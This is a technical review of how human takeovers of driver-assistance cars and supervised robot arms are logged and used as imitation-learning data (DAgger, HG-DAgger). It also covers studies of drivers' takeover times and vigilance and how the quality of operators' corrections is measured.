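# How reliable human takeover corrections are as training data for autonomous vehicles and robots

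## What a takeover records and how it becomes training data

Many automated vehicles and robots operate under a supervisor, a person who watches the machine and can take control at any moment. A takeover is when the supervisor takes control, and a correction is the actions they then perform until they give it back. The rest of the time, the machine follows a policy, a learned rule that maps what the system observes (camera images, speed, joint positions) to what it does next. Developers log takeovers and train later versions of the policy on them, since the log pairs situations the policy seems to have handled badly with a person's response to each. How much this helps depends on when and why people take over, and how well they act once in control.

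### The log of a takeover

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on a collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. Each 20-second clip is centered on the moment the driver assistance switched off. It contains the front-camera video, the car's speed and acceleration, the steering angle and torque, readings from both pedals, the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and the state of the automated system. In one example, a car under factory driver assistance was closing on a slower vehicle. The system left the acceleration near zero for much of the approach and slowed the car only late, and the driver took over and braked hard.

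Drivers often act before the assistance switches off, so the switch-off is a convenient but imprecise marker of when a takeover begins. In the part of the collection that Wang and Zhou reviewed by hand, 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering began while the assistance was still on. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, or about eight samples at the highest recording rate, so sorting training data by the on/off signal labels the driver's first few actions as automated driving. Some corrections involve no switch-off at all. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the Tesla owner's-manual page on the company's driver-assistance system, a driver may lightly press the accelerator when the car fails to move on from a stop sign or traffic light. The system stays engaged, so a log organised around disengagements omits the correction.

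On a robot arm, a takeover is slower and simpler. RLinf's *Using HG-DAgger with Franka*, documentation for a robot-training software package, describes a set-up in which a Franka arm picks up and places objects while an operator holds a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that can be pushed, pulled and twisted. If the gripper comes down a centimetre to one side of a block, the operator can push the knob to shift the arm over, then let the policy carry on once the arm has gripped the block.

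At each time step, the robot's log records camera frames, the state of the arm, the action, and who produced the action. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes training across 96 robots, uses a number m_t for this, equal to 1 when a person supplied the action at time t and 0 when the policy did. Many current robot policies output actions in chunks, which are short runs of consecutive movements. In that paper's system, a chunk becomes a training target only if a person supplied every action in it, so the policy learns nothing from a correction shorter than one chunk.

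Takeover records from cars and robots have the same parts: the automated control before the takeover, the moment of takeover, the correction and the release. The last seconds before the takeover (the pre-takeover window) presumably contain the mistake. The records also cover stretches in which nobody intervened, but many datasets cut these. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept whole drives in *BATON*, a benchmark with 1,793 takeovers and 1,800 switches from manual to assisted driving in 162 hours, or about eleven takeovers per recorded hour. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), which uses robots with two arms and dexterous hands, likewise describes recording each run from start to finish, including both autonomous and human segments.

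### Who takes over, and who asked

A driver can end Tesla's automated driving by pressing the brake, pressing a button on the steering wheel or turning the wheel with some force. The system can also disengage by itself, in which case a chime sounds, a message appears saying that self-driving is aborting, and the driver must steer at once. This alert has a known time, so an analyst can measure how long the driver took to respond, and it shows that the system had detected a limit of its own. When the driver starts the takeover, nobody knows when the driver first saw something wrong.

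*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) notes that most studies deal with takeovers that the system requests, although driver-initiated takeovers are more common on real roads. Driver-initiated takeovers are arguably more valuable for training because they point to failures that the system did not flag. Robots can also request takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) cites ThriftyDAgger, a method that brings in the human depending on how novel and how risky the current state is.

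The data come from three different settings. In the first, private drivers use driver assistance to get somewhere, and teaching the car is at most a side effect. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, a news report from May 2026, reports nearly half a million active subscribers to Tesla's system. After a takeover, the car displays a prompt for the driver's reason. Drivers could once ignore this prompt, which disappeared after a few seconds. Since a software update in late April 2026, it stays on the screen until the driver picks a reason (preference, discomfort, navigation or critical) or records a voice note, so more of the logs now include a label for the driver's motive.

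Paid safety drivers sit in test cars and supervise them. Wayve (2019), a British self-driving company, reported that in its first demonstration a car learned to follow a lane from scratch, using a safety driver's occasional interventions as the training signal. Robot operators use a remote-control device in a laboratory or workplace, usually at low speed and with less at stake than on a road.

Academic driving researchers have had little access to takeover data. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, note the lack of open data and use a rule-based planner in a simulator as their expert. The planner has perfect knowledge of the surrounding traffic. It takes over when it predicts a collision or when its steering command differs from the policy's by more than a set threshold, and it keeps control for exactly two seconds. Unlike a human driver, it doesn't get bored or startled, so good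 results from its takeovers are weak evidence about human takeovers.

### Imitation learning and unfamiliar states

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a person performs the task, the system records each observation with the person's action, and a learning algorithm fits a function that predicts the action from the observation.

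The training examples come from states a competent person visits, but the trained policy's own actions determine which states it visits. A small steering error puts the car slightly off its line. The demonstrations contain few examples from that position, so the next prediction is worse and the car drifts further. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length.

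Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed this with a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. They trained a simple steering controller on laps by a human player. More laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps all looked alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. The problem was even plainer in a second game, where the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The learned player got stuck right up against the obstacles, a position the expert's data hardly covered.

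Their remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The current policy runs, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the right action. The algorithm adds these state-action pairs to all earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

DAgger works better when the expert is a computer program than when it is a person. In its purest form, the person steers while the policy's commands move the car, so the person gets no feedback from the wheel. In a mixed form, a weighted random choice at each time step determines whether the person or the policy controls the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that people experience this as a lag in the controls and begin to overcorrect, which spoils the labels the method needs. Letting a half-trained policy drive when nobody can stop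 it is also unsafe.

### The HG-DAgger loop

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the person decide when to take or return control. It has become the standard way to learn from takeovers.

1. A person demonstrates the task, and behavioural cloning on these demonstrations produces a first policy. Kelly and colleagues used 10,000 recorded actions.
2. The policy runs, and the person watches.
3. When the person judges that the system has entered an unsafe region, the person takes control. In the test car it was enough to turn the steering wheel.
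4. The person brings the system back to a safe and stable state. The system stores each observation with the human action, and it does so only during this stretch.
5. The person returns control, in the test car by pressing a button, and the run continues.
6. After a number of runs, the algorithm adds the corrections to the training set and trains a new policy on everything collected so far. The loop then restarts at step 2 with that policy.

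The car experiment went through five such rounds, each with about 2,000 new human actions. The car was real, but the two-lane road and the parked vehicles on it were simulated. One person monitored safety while another supervised the policy with a second steering wheel and pedals. In the final test on five obstacle layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and behavioural cloning had one collision and six road departures. These counts are too small to distinguish HG-DAgger from DAgger. The larger simulated trials did favour HG-DAgger, and DAgger became unstable in their later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspected that perceived lag caused this instability but did not test it.

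They also used the timing of takeovers to set a threshold for the policy's doubt. The policy was an ensemble of neural networks, and the disagreement among them measured its doubt. The threshold was the average doubt at the moments when the person stepped in. In simulation, runs that started in states below the threshold had about one-twelfth the collision rate of runs that started above it.

The method has changed little since. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) keeps only the human-controlled samples from successful episodes as correction data and gives each the same weight as an original demonstration.

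### The supervisor as two functions

A supervisor makes two separate contributions to the data: when to act and how. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, write them as two functions. The gate g gives the probability that the person is in control, given the recent history τ of states and actions. The human policy π_h gives the probability of each action the person might then choose. With π for the learned policy and s for the current state, the behaviour that the machine actually executes is the mixture

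π_mix(a | s, τ) = g(τ) · π_h(a | τ) + (1 − g(τ)) · π(a | s).

If the person has a 0.1 chance of taking over at some moment and would brake with probability 0.9, while the policy would brake with probability 0.2, the car brakes with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. Kelly and colleagues used a stricter gate, which equals 1 whenever the state lies outside the set the person considers safe and 0 otherwise.

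HG-DAgger collects samples of π_h only where the gate has opened, so the log doesn't include what the person would have done in the pre-takeover window, when a better action would have mattered most. A developer can run the stored observations through the policy to find out what it would have done during the correction, but can't recover the person's missing actions this way.

### Value, action value and advantage

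Judging whether an action was good requires a measure of what follows from it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses rewards to train policies, provides three such measures. They are simplest when a task either succeeds or fails.

The value V(s) is how well the task will go from state s if the policy continues as usual. If an arm holds a peg above a hole and V = 0.7, the policy will finish the insertion in 70% of attempts from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the same estimate after a particular first action a. If Q = 0.9 for moving two millimetres to the left, the policy will succeed in 90% of attempts when it continues from that movement. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. In this example it is +0.2.

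The asterisk in V* and Q* means that they assume the best possible behaviour from then on. No action can therefore have a positive advantage against V*, and the size of a negative advantage shows how far the action was from optimal. Takeover logs don't record any of these quantities, so a trained model has to estimate them, and its estimates contain errors.

### Four assumptions

Copying corrections as if they were expert demonstrations makes sense under four assumptions. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues are unusually open about these in *Learning from Interventions*. They assume that the person regards some region of states and actions as good enough, leaves the robot alone inside it, takes over as soon as the robot leaves it, and brings the robot back along a near-optimal path.

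One assumption is that the human takes over promptly, so that the correction starts where the trouble starts. At 100 km/h, a two-second delay means the correction starts about 56 metres further down the road. The data then show how to escape an emergency, but not how braking lightly earlier would have prevented it.

The takeover must also mark a mistake by the policy. In a discretionary takeover, the driver acts out of comfort, habit, route or preference, such as to stop for coffee, when the policy has done nothing wrong. This can look just like a repair in the vehicle signals.

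The third assumption, that the person's actions are near-optimal, matters most in HG-DAgger, which copies whatever the person did, including any jerk of the wheel in the first half second. Even methods that grade actions can make this assumption. *Meituan-Robotics-0* also describes a training stage that uses estimated advantages to sort action chunks into better and worse, but automatically labels human-controlled chunks as better. Humanoid robots are hard to control remotely, so *ROVE* (2026) drops the assumption for them and treats corrections as a mixture of good and bad.

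Last, the absence of a takeover implies that the policy was doing well enough. HG-DAgger makes no direct use of this because it discards the automated stretches. Spencer and colleagues label the early part of each automated stretch as good enough and the final part before a takeover as bad, then train an action-value function to be consistent with both labels. This extracts far more information from the same supervision time, provided that the person was watching and would have taken over if the policy had done badly.

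## How quickly drivers take over and how well they control the car afterwards

Learning from corrections works best when the driver takes over promptly and then drives well. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have measured both in automated cars, mostly since about 2010, to find out whether a driver can serve as a safe backup. Their experiments show how long drivers tend to take to respond, how often they fail to act, and how long they need before they drive normally again. The experiments don't compare a driver's actions with those of an ideal driver in the same position, because none of the researchers set out to judge training data.

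### Takeover times after a request

In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator while the automation drives, sometimes reading or playing a game. Then an alarm signals the driver to take control (a takeover request), or a hazard such as a stationary car appears. The takeover time runs from that moment to the driver's first real input, which many researchers define as turning the steering wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down.

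*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of takeover time with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 mean takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one condition. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from drivers who were given a 60-second countdown and used part of it before taking over.

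Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, correlated conditions with takeover times across experiments, and fitted a regression model that combined the two approaches. The comparisons within an experiment are the best evidence of cause, because the two conditions differ in little besides the factor being tested.

Urgency had a large effect on takeover time in all three analyses. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average when a collision was at most eight seconds away or when they were told to respond as fast as possible. They took 3.95 seconds when no collision threatened or when it was at least 15 seconds away. Drivers with spare time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 83 articles and estimated that drivers take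 about 0.27 seconds longer for each extra second available. A slow takeover in a calm situation is therefore weak evidence that the driver wasn't paying attention.

Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, mostly because the driver has to put it down and move their hands to the wheel. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers took over about a second faster the second time. They gained about another half second when they could anticipate the request, for instance because it came at regular intervals. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so the averages include many practised responses. If a private driver's car hasn't made a serious mistake for a month, their takeover time is probably closer to that of a first trial than to the average.

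The spread of takeover times matters too, because a developer might look for the policy's mistake a fixed number of seconds before each takeover. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, so takeover times tend to vary more in conditions where drivers are slower. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, adds that the distributions usually have a long right tail, meaning that most drivers respond fairly quickly but a minority take much longer.

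In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers in moderate traffic needed an average of 3.32 seconds to take over after a request (standard deviation 1.44 seconds). If these times are log-normally distributed, as data with a long right tail often are, one driver in twenty responds within about 1.5 seconds and one in twenty needs more than 6. At the experiment's speed of 120 km/h, a car travels about 150 metres in the 4.5 seconds between those times. Counting back 3.32 seconds from the takeover would give a point almost two seconds before the request for the fast driver and almost three seconds after it for the slow one.

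### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Simulator participants usually know that something will happen, which probably makes them faster. They also know that a crash won't hurt them, which may make them slower, and the net effect is unclear. Zhang and colleagues therefore trust the direction of the effects more than the number of seconds.

Liang and colleagues compare the simulator average with 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The mean takeover time in the real cars was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. The means for single manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The use of real cars rather than simulators probably explains only part of the difference. The manufacturers' cases are likely to come mainly from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road, whereas most conditions in the meta-analysis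 gave participants something else to do. The manufacturers may also have started timing at different points.

Drivers who never take over have no takeover time, so the studies in the meta-analysis generally left them out of the mean. Suppose ten drivers each have seven seconds before a collision, the most common time budget in the experiments that McDonald and colleagues reviewed. If eight take over after two seconds and two do nothing, the reported mean is two seconds. A takeover log would also omit the two failures, because those drivers made no corrections.

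### Takeovers without a request

Most takeovers in ordinary driving come without a request, but only 34 of the 520 mean takeover times in the meta-analysis were for unrequested takeovers. Zhang and colleagues also excluded purely voluntary takeovers, so every driver in their data was responding to a request or to a critical event on the road. Takeover time could therefore be measured from a definite starting point.

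When a policy makes a mistake without raising an alarm, the delay has three parts:

delay = time to notice + time to decide + time to act.

A takeover request alerts drivers that they need to take control, which leaves them much less to notice and decide for themselves. Without a request, a driver may see the problem but wait to see whether the car will correct it.

Suppose the policy lets the car drift sideways at 0.2 metres per second, and the driver notices after 2.5 seconds, when the car is half a metre off its line. The driver waits another second to see whether the car will steer back, then needs half a second to turn the wheel, so the correction starts four seconds after the drift began. If an alarm had sounded at the start of the drift, the driver might have responded in half that time.

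In experiments that tested drivers both with and without a takeover request, the request shortened the takeover time by 0.58 seconds on average. The benefit is probably larger for subtle mistakes by the policy, because even the conditions without a request began with a definite event that could prompt a takeover. The raw average takeover time was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), but experiments that let drivers look away from the road were also much more likely to use requests, so this comparison mixes the effect of the request with the effect of looking away.

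A driver who sees trouble coming can also take over before the policy makes a mistake. Automation seems to make this less common. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared ordinary driving with Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching the road. Most drivers acted proactively when they drove themselves. Under automation, their first relevant manoeuvre came later and left less time before a collision. The study found one isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, which it reports as a possible false positive. This suggests that most of the delay came after drivers had seen the hazard.

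Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, found that the time people spent looking away from the road affected neither how many imminent hazards they detected nor how fast they reacted. Participants worked on visual tasks of various lengths, then saw a road scene and pressed a hand-held button as soon as they detected a hazard. An imminent hazard straight ahead seems to capture attention by itself. This is reassuring about emergencies, but less so about training data, because the most useful takeovers often come before the danger is obvious. Participants also didn't have to decide whether to leave the problem to the car, as a real driver would.

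### Missed hazards and declining vigilance

People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked participants to monitor the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. Participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. They detected 30% fewer at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They rated the task as demanding and stressful. Greenlee and DeLucia found a similar decline in a later study, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019).

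This decline can distort a takeover log even if the policy performs equally well throughout. Suppose the policy makes ten mistakes early in a drive and ten late in it, and the driver catches eight of the first ten. After a 30% drop, the driver catches only five or six of the last ten. The log would contain fewer takeovers from late in the drive, which a developer could misread as better driving by the policy. This example assumes that people miss a policy's mistakes at the same rate as road hazards, which the vigilance experiment didn't test.

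Drivers can also watch the road and still fail to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) with 106 Volvo employees in a car on a test track. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h while the participant supervised. After half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved around a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag, fully revealing the obstacle about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it.

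In the first of the three experiments, the car braked by itself. Only one of the 30 participants steered before the car braked, and one had fallen asleep. In the other two experiments, 76 participants had to avoid the obstacle themselves, and 21 of them (28%) crashed even though they were looking at it.

Some drivers crashed despite training and reminders. Sixty of the 76 participants had taken a 30-minute course which explained that the car wouldn't detect objects on the road. Thirty of them received reminders to watch the road, and seven crashed. The other 30 received reminders both to watch the road and to keep their hands on the wheel, and nine crashed. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. Of the 16 trained participants who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Several had expected the car to handle the obstacle.

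Halfway through the drive in the second experiment, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, which is closer to a typical policy mistake. Six of the 16 participants (38%) did nothing, and the car steered back by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. HG-DAgger would have learned nothing from those six drives, and a method that treats the absence of a takeover as approval would have learned that drifting into the next lane is acceptable.

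These miss rates may not carry over to public roads. The participants knew they were in a study, two test leaders sat in the car, and there was no traffic in the next lane. Some participants said hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. The swerving vehicle also left very little time to react, so the crash rate applies more to sudden emergencies than to slow ones. The lane drift left more time, but 16 people are too few for a precise estimate.

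Evidence on silent failures, in which the automation fails or reaches a limit without warning, was still limited when McDonald and colleagues reviewed it. One simulator experiment in their review, by Strand and colleagues, compared a complete failure of Level 2 automation with a failure of adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance. Drivers using Level 2 automation more often reached a point where they could no longer avoid a collision than drivers using adaptive cruise control did.

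### Braking and steering after the takeover

Researchers mostly judge how well a driver controls the car after taking over by the car's motion. Common measures are the strongest braking or sideways acceleration, how much the steering angle or the car's position in its lane varies, and the shortest time to collision. Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 30 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second has three seconds left.

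Liang and colleagues identified 38 indicators of takeover performance in use and found no generally accepted standard. The indicators can also conflict. A driver who brakes abruptly may keep a longer time to collision and so appear safer, but the correction also gives the policy an example of harsh braking. Filtering corrections by one of these indicators therefore selects for driving style as well as safety.

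McDonald and colleagues consider separately what affects when drivers take over and what affects how they drive afterwards. The time available, previous takeovers, silent failures (those without a warning) and the use of handheld devices affect both. Other factors, including fatigue, alcohol and tasks that leave the hands free, have a clearer effect on control than on timing. Checking only that drivers responded quickly would therefore miss much of what makes a correction poor.

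| Factor | Effect on takeover time | Effect on control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Less time before the hazard | About 0.27 s shorter for each second lost | Stronger braking and sideways acceleration, more crashes |
| Handheld device | Up to 1.6 s longer | Larger lane deviations, shorter gaps in time to the vehicle ahead |
| Secondary task with free hands | Mixed results | More braking instead of steering, larger steering movements |
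| Dense traffic | Longer in several studies | More braking, shorter time to collision, more crashes |
| Bad weather | Longer in fog, in one study | Smaller gaps, more variable steering |

A fast takeover can be a warning sign, because drivers respond sooner but control the car more harshly when they have less time. If a developer kept only the quickest responses, the training set would contain a larger share of emergency manoeuvres. Good control seems to require much more time than the first input does. Liang and colleagues compared the time allowances recommended in ten studies with the takeover times in those studies, and found that the allowances left an average of six seconds after the driver's first input.

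Delay and poor control are hard to separate in these experiments. A driver who was reading a message may brake hard because they reacted too late for a gentler response, or they may misjudge the situation and brake harder than necessary. McDonald and colleagues point out that the published results often aren't enough to determine which happened.

For imitation learning, it matters whether the driver needed to brake hard. If a collision is two seconds away, hard braking may be the right label for that state, even though an attentive driver would never have reached it. Needless hard braking is a wrong label, and the policy learns to repeat it. To tell necessary from needless braking, an experiment would have to compare what the driver did with the best action available from the same position and speed.

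The reason a driver braked can also be unclear. Drivers who had been busy with another task were more likely to brake than to steer around the hazard. McDonald and colleagues suggest that some of them brake to buy time while they work out what is happening. This is sensible for a person who has just looked up from a phone, but imitation would teach a policy to slow down in the same situations, even though it has been processing every camera frame and doesn't need the extra time.

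### How long control takes to settle

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how long drivers need before their steering becomes steady. They report results for 37 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The automation steered the car and controlled its speed, up to 70 mph, on a motorway with gentle curves. In one drive it switched off after every six minutes of automated driving, so that drivers could learn to expect it. In another it switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. The driver then had to steer for at least a minute before the automation came back on.

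In both drives, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise, measured by how much the car wandered within its lane in each five-second interval. After the first ten seconds or so, their steering was steadier in the drive with the fixed, predictable schedule. They also slowed down more when the handover depended on where they were looking, to an average minimum speed of 26.5 metres per second, compared with 29.5 on the fixed schedule. A policy that imitated these drivers could learn to slow down on an open motorway for reasons unrelated to traffic.

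These figures probably overstate the problem for a driver who chooses to take over. In the experiment, the automation determined when the driver had to take over, and in one of the two drives it was set to do this when the driver wasn't watching. Someone who has been following the road with their hands on the wheel should need less time. But all the participants had used the same simulator and its automation in two earlier studies, so newcomers might need longer.

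Changes in how the car responds may add to the difficulty. At ordinary speeds, a given steering angle puts the car on a curve of roughly constant radius R, and the sideways acceleration on that curve is

a = v² / R,

where v is the speed. On a curve with a radius of 500 metres, the sideways acceleration is about 0.56 m/s² at 60 km/h and 2.2 m/s² at 120 km/h. A driver who last steered at 60 km/h and takes over at 120 therefore gets four times the sideways acceleration from the same movement of the wheel. The first movement is likely to be too large, and a second one in the opposite direction has to undo it.

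In the first part of a correction, the adaptation stage, the driver is still adjusting to the car's position and motion. Discarding this stage may leave little of the correction. The clips that Wang and Zhou analysed end ten seconds after the assistance switched off. If drivers on the road needed as long as those in the Leeds simulator, none of those clips would reach steady manual driving. The first few seconds also contain the driver's response to whatever prompted the takeover. When a driver takes over to brake for a slower vehicle, for example, most of the braking may happen before the steering has settled, and discarding the adaptation stage would then remove the action that the policy had failed to take.

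## When robot operators step in and how good their corrections are

With a simulated robot, researchers can compare a person's action with the best action available from the same position, a comparison missing from the driving experiments. Teegavarapu and colleagues made this comparison with eight people who had experience operating robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks from Robomimic, a standard collection of pick-and-place and assembly problems. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded time steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them.

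Participants watched the arm through two camera views, one of the workspace and one close to the gripper, and took over with a SpaceMouse. The policy kept learning from its own attempts and from the corrections during each run, so participants saw it at different levels of skill.

To judge the corrections, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate reference policy for each task, rewarded only for completing the task. They also trained the value functions V* and Q*, which define what counts as good throughout the study. An action scores badly if Q* predicts that it delays success, even if an experienced operator would find it sensible.

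### Takeovers and stalled progress

In the recorded data, the robot's progress over the last k steps, V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}), was lower before takeovers than at other times, for every participant and every task. The ratio of the current action's value to the best action's, Q*(s, a_π) / Q*(s, a*), was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. Researchers who simulate supervisors, however, often assume that a person takes over when the robot's current action is much worse than the best one.

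According to this finding, people tend to take over when each of the robot's movements looks like a reasonable attempt but the robot is no closer to finishing than it was several seconds ago. For example, a gripper might close just beside a can, lift, come down again and miss again.

The researchers also tested how well recent progress predicts interventions in data they had held back. A rule based on progress found 61% of the interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on the current action. But only 17.5% of the progress rule's alarms were correct, compared with 11% for the action rule and 8% for random guessing at the rate people intervened. Recent progress therefore helps predict when people step in, but it leaves most of the timing unexplained.

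The finding may partly reflect the study's protocol, which had participants intervene when the robot seemed to be failing or making insufficient progress. Reaction time could also produce the same pattern. If the gripper knocks a can over and the operator takes over a second later, the value has already dropped, but the robot's current action may be good. The data would then show poor recent progress even though the operator responded to a single mistake. The best-fitting version of the progress rule required V* to fall by about 0.16 over nine steps, which seems more like a setback than a standstill. To tell whether operators were responding to poor progress or to a single mistake, an analyst would have to look for one clearly bad action shortly before each takeover.

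Operators of XPENG Robotics' humanoid seem to step in both after repeated failed attempts and when they expect a failure. *ROVE* reports that when the robot was putting bread into a toaster, they mostly took over after it had tried three to five times and was still out of line with the slot. When it was erasing a whiteboard, they also stepped in when it was about to fumble the eraser or was wiping in a direction that didn't lead to the writing.

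A larger study only partly supports the stall account. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people, who pushed a real robot arm by hand when it seemed likely to put a block in the wrong place. A model that used seven features of the arm's motion predicted the timing of corrections better than one that used only the efficiency of its path. The researchers conclude that people respond to the history of the motion. However, both models processed the motion as a sequence, so the comparison shows that several features matter but does not isolate the effect of history.

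Their predictions improved in most stages when they left out the arm's distance from its goal. This may not rule out lack of progress as the trigger for stepping in, because distance at one moment doesn't show whether the arm is getting closer. This arm also followed a smooth planned path, so people had few stalls to react to.

### Late and inconsistent timing

People in that set-up often waited until the movement was almost over to correct the robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 60 participants that compared a weak robot, which would have succeeded in 25% of trials without help, with a competent one, which would have succeeded in 75%. When the arm took ordinary, efficient paths, people corrected the weak robot with 4.6% of the path left on average, and the competent one earlier,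 with 14.2% left.

The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and wait longer before correcting it. They suggest that people instead held it to a higher standard and gave the weak robot the benefit of the doubt. People also corrected the competent robot in 9.8% of the trials in which it would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the weak robot. They missed 2.8% of the competent robot's failures and 11.3% of the weak robot's. If people respond the same way as a single policy improves, they will take over sooner in later rounds of training, and a larger share of their takeovers will be unnecessary. The experiment didn't test this, because each participant saw only one level of competence.

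The same person watching the same failure doesn't always choose the same moment to intervene. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second, and for one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. People may take less care marking a video than they would with a live robot, because marking a video has no consequences. But repeated viewing should have made the operators more consistent, because they knew what was coming.

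The direction of a correction may be more regular than its timing. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), a detector trained on the robot's behaviour just before takeovers found 17 of 36 new takeovers in a marker-insertion task. The arm had seven joints, but in each of three tasks, two or three directions of joint movement accounted for at least 96% of the corrections' squared size. Some of this regularity presumably comes from the task, since there are a limited number of ways to move a marker towards a hole.

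### How far corrections fall short of the best action

Teegavarapu and colleagues measure the quality of an action by how much it delays success. Their suboptimality score is

suboptimality(s, a) = 1 + log_γ(Q*(s, a) / Q*(s, a*)) / log_γ Q*(s, a*) = n(s, a) / n(s, a*).

Here a* is the best action, and n is the number of steps to the goal after a given action. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and reduces the value of success with each step of delay. If success is worth 1 and is n steps away, Q* is γⁿ, so the base-γ logarithm of Q* is n.

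Suppose γ = 0.99 and a gripper could finish in 20 steps, but the operator bumps the object and finishing now takes 60. The values before and after the bump are 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818 and 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.547. Their ratio, 0.669, corresponds to 40 extra steps, so the score is 1 + 40/20 = 3.

Human actions had a mean score of 3.16 during corrections and 1.91 during demonstrations of the same tasks, where higher is worse. The reference policy scored 1.00 by construction. Every participant scored worse on corrections than on demonstrations.

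This doesn't mean that corrections took three times as long as necessary, because Q* assumes perfect behaviour after the first action. A small movement in the wrong direction should therefore add about two steps, one for the movement and one to undo it. High scores must come from serious mistakes, from states very close to the goal, or from errors in Q*. Two steps from the goal, a 1% error in the estimated value is enough to change the score by 0.5.

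The gap between corrections and demonstrations is more informative than either number alone, because the same value function scored both. But corrections begin where the robot was in trouble, while demonstrations begin from an ordinary position, which could explain part of the gap. If different people recorded the demonstrations, their skill could also contribute.

A second score covers a whole correction segment of k steps:

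progress = (1/k) · log_γ(V*(s_t) / V*(s_{t+k})).

The score is roughly how many steps closer to the goal the arm gets for each step the person controls it. If a correction lasts 30 steps and takes the arm from 50 steps away to 35, the score is 15/30 = 0.5. If the arm instead ends up 56 steps away, the score is −0.2.

The score was below 1 in 83.0% of segments, but that is a strict standard, since a score of 1 means keeping up with the reference policy. More worryingly, 30.1% of segments had a negative score, meaning the arm ended further from success than it started. Sensible retreats shouldn't explain this, because when the gripper has to back away before it can grasp again, an accurate V* counts that movement as progress along the shortest route.

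A correction's value for training also depends on whether the person did better than the policy would have. The human action had a higher Q* than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. These percentages don't measure the size of each improvement, and preventing one object from falling can outweigh many slightly slow movements. Random errors in Q* would also pull the percentages towards 50% where the two actions were almost equally good.

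Corrections may be least consistent in the states that demand the most skill. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined 20 human demonstrations of a robot hanging up a decorative knot. People acted similarly when they picked up the knot but varied much more in states that required high precision. The researchers took this as a sign that people are less reliable in those states, though some of the variation could also come from equally good ways of doing the same thing.

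### Corrections that follow another strategy

In the eight-person study, Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared people's corrections with what the fully trained policy would do in the same states. The policy's actions differed from the human ones and had values at least as high. Both people and policies succeeded in about 70–80% of attempts, so the researchers think they had mostly found different ways to do the task. For example, one might grasp an object from the left and the other from the right.

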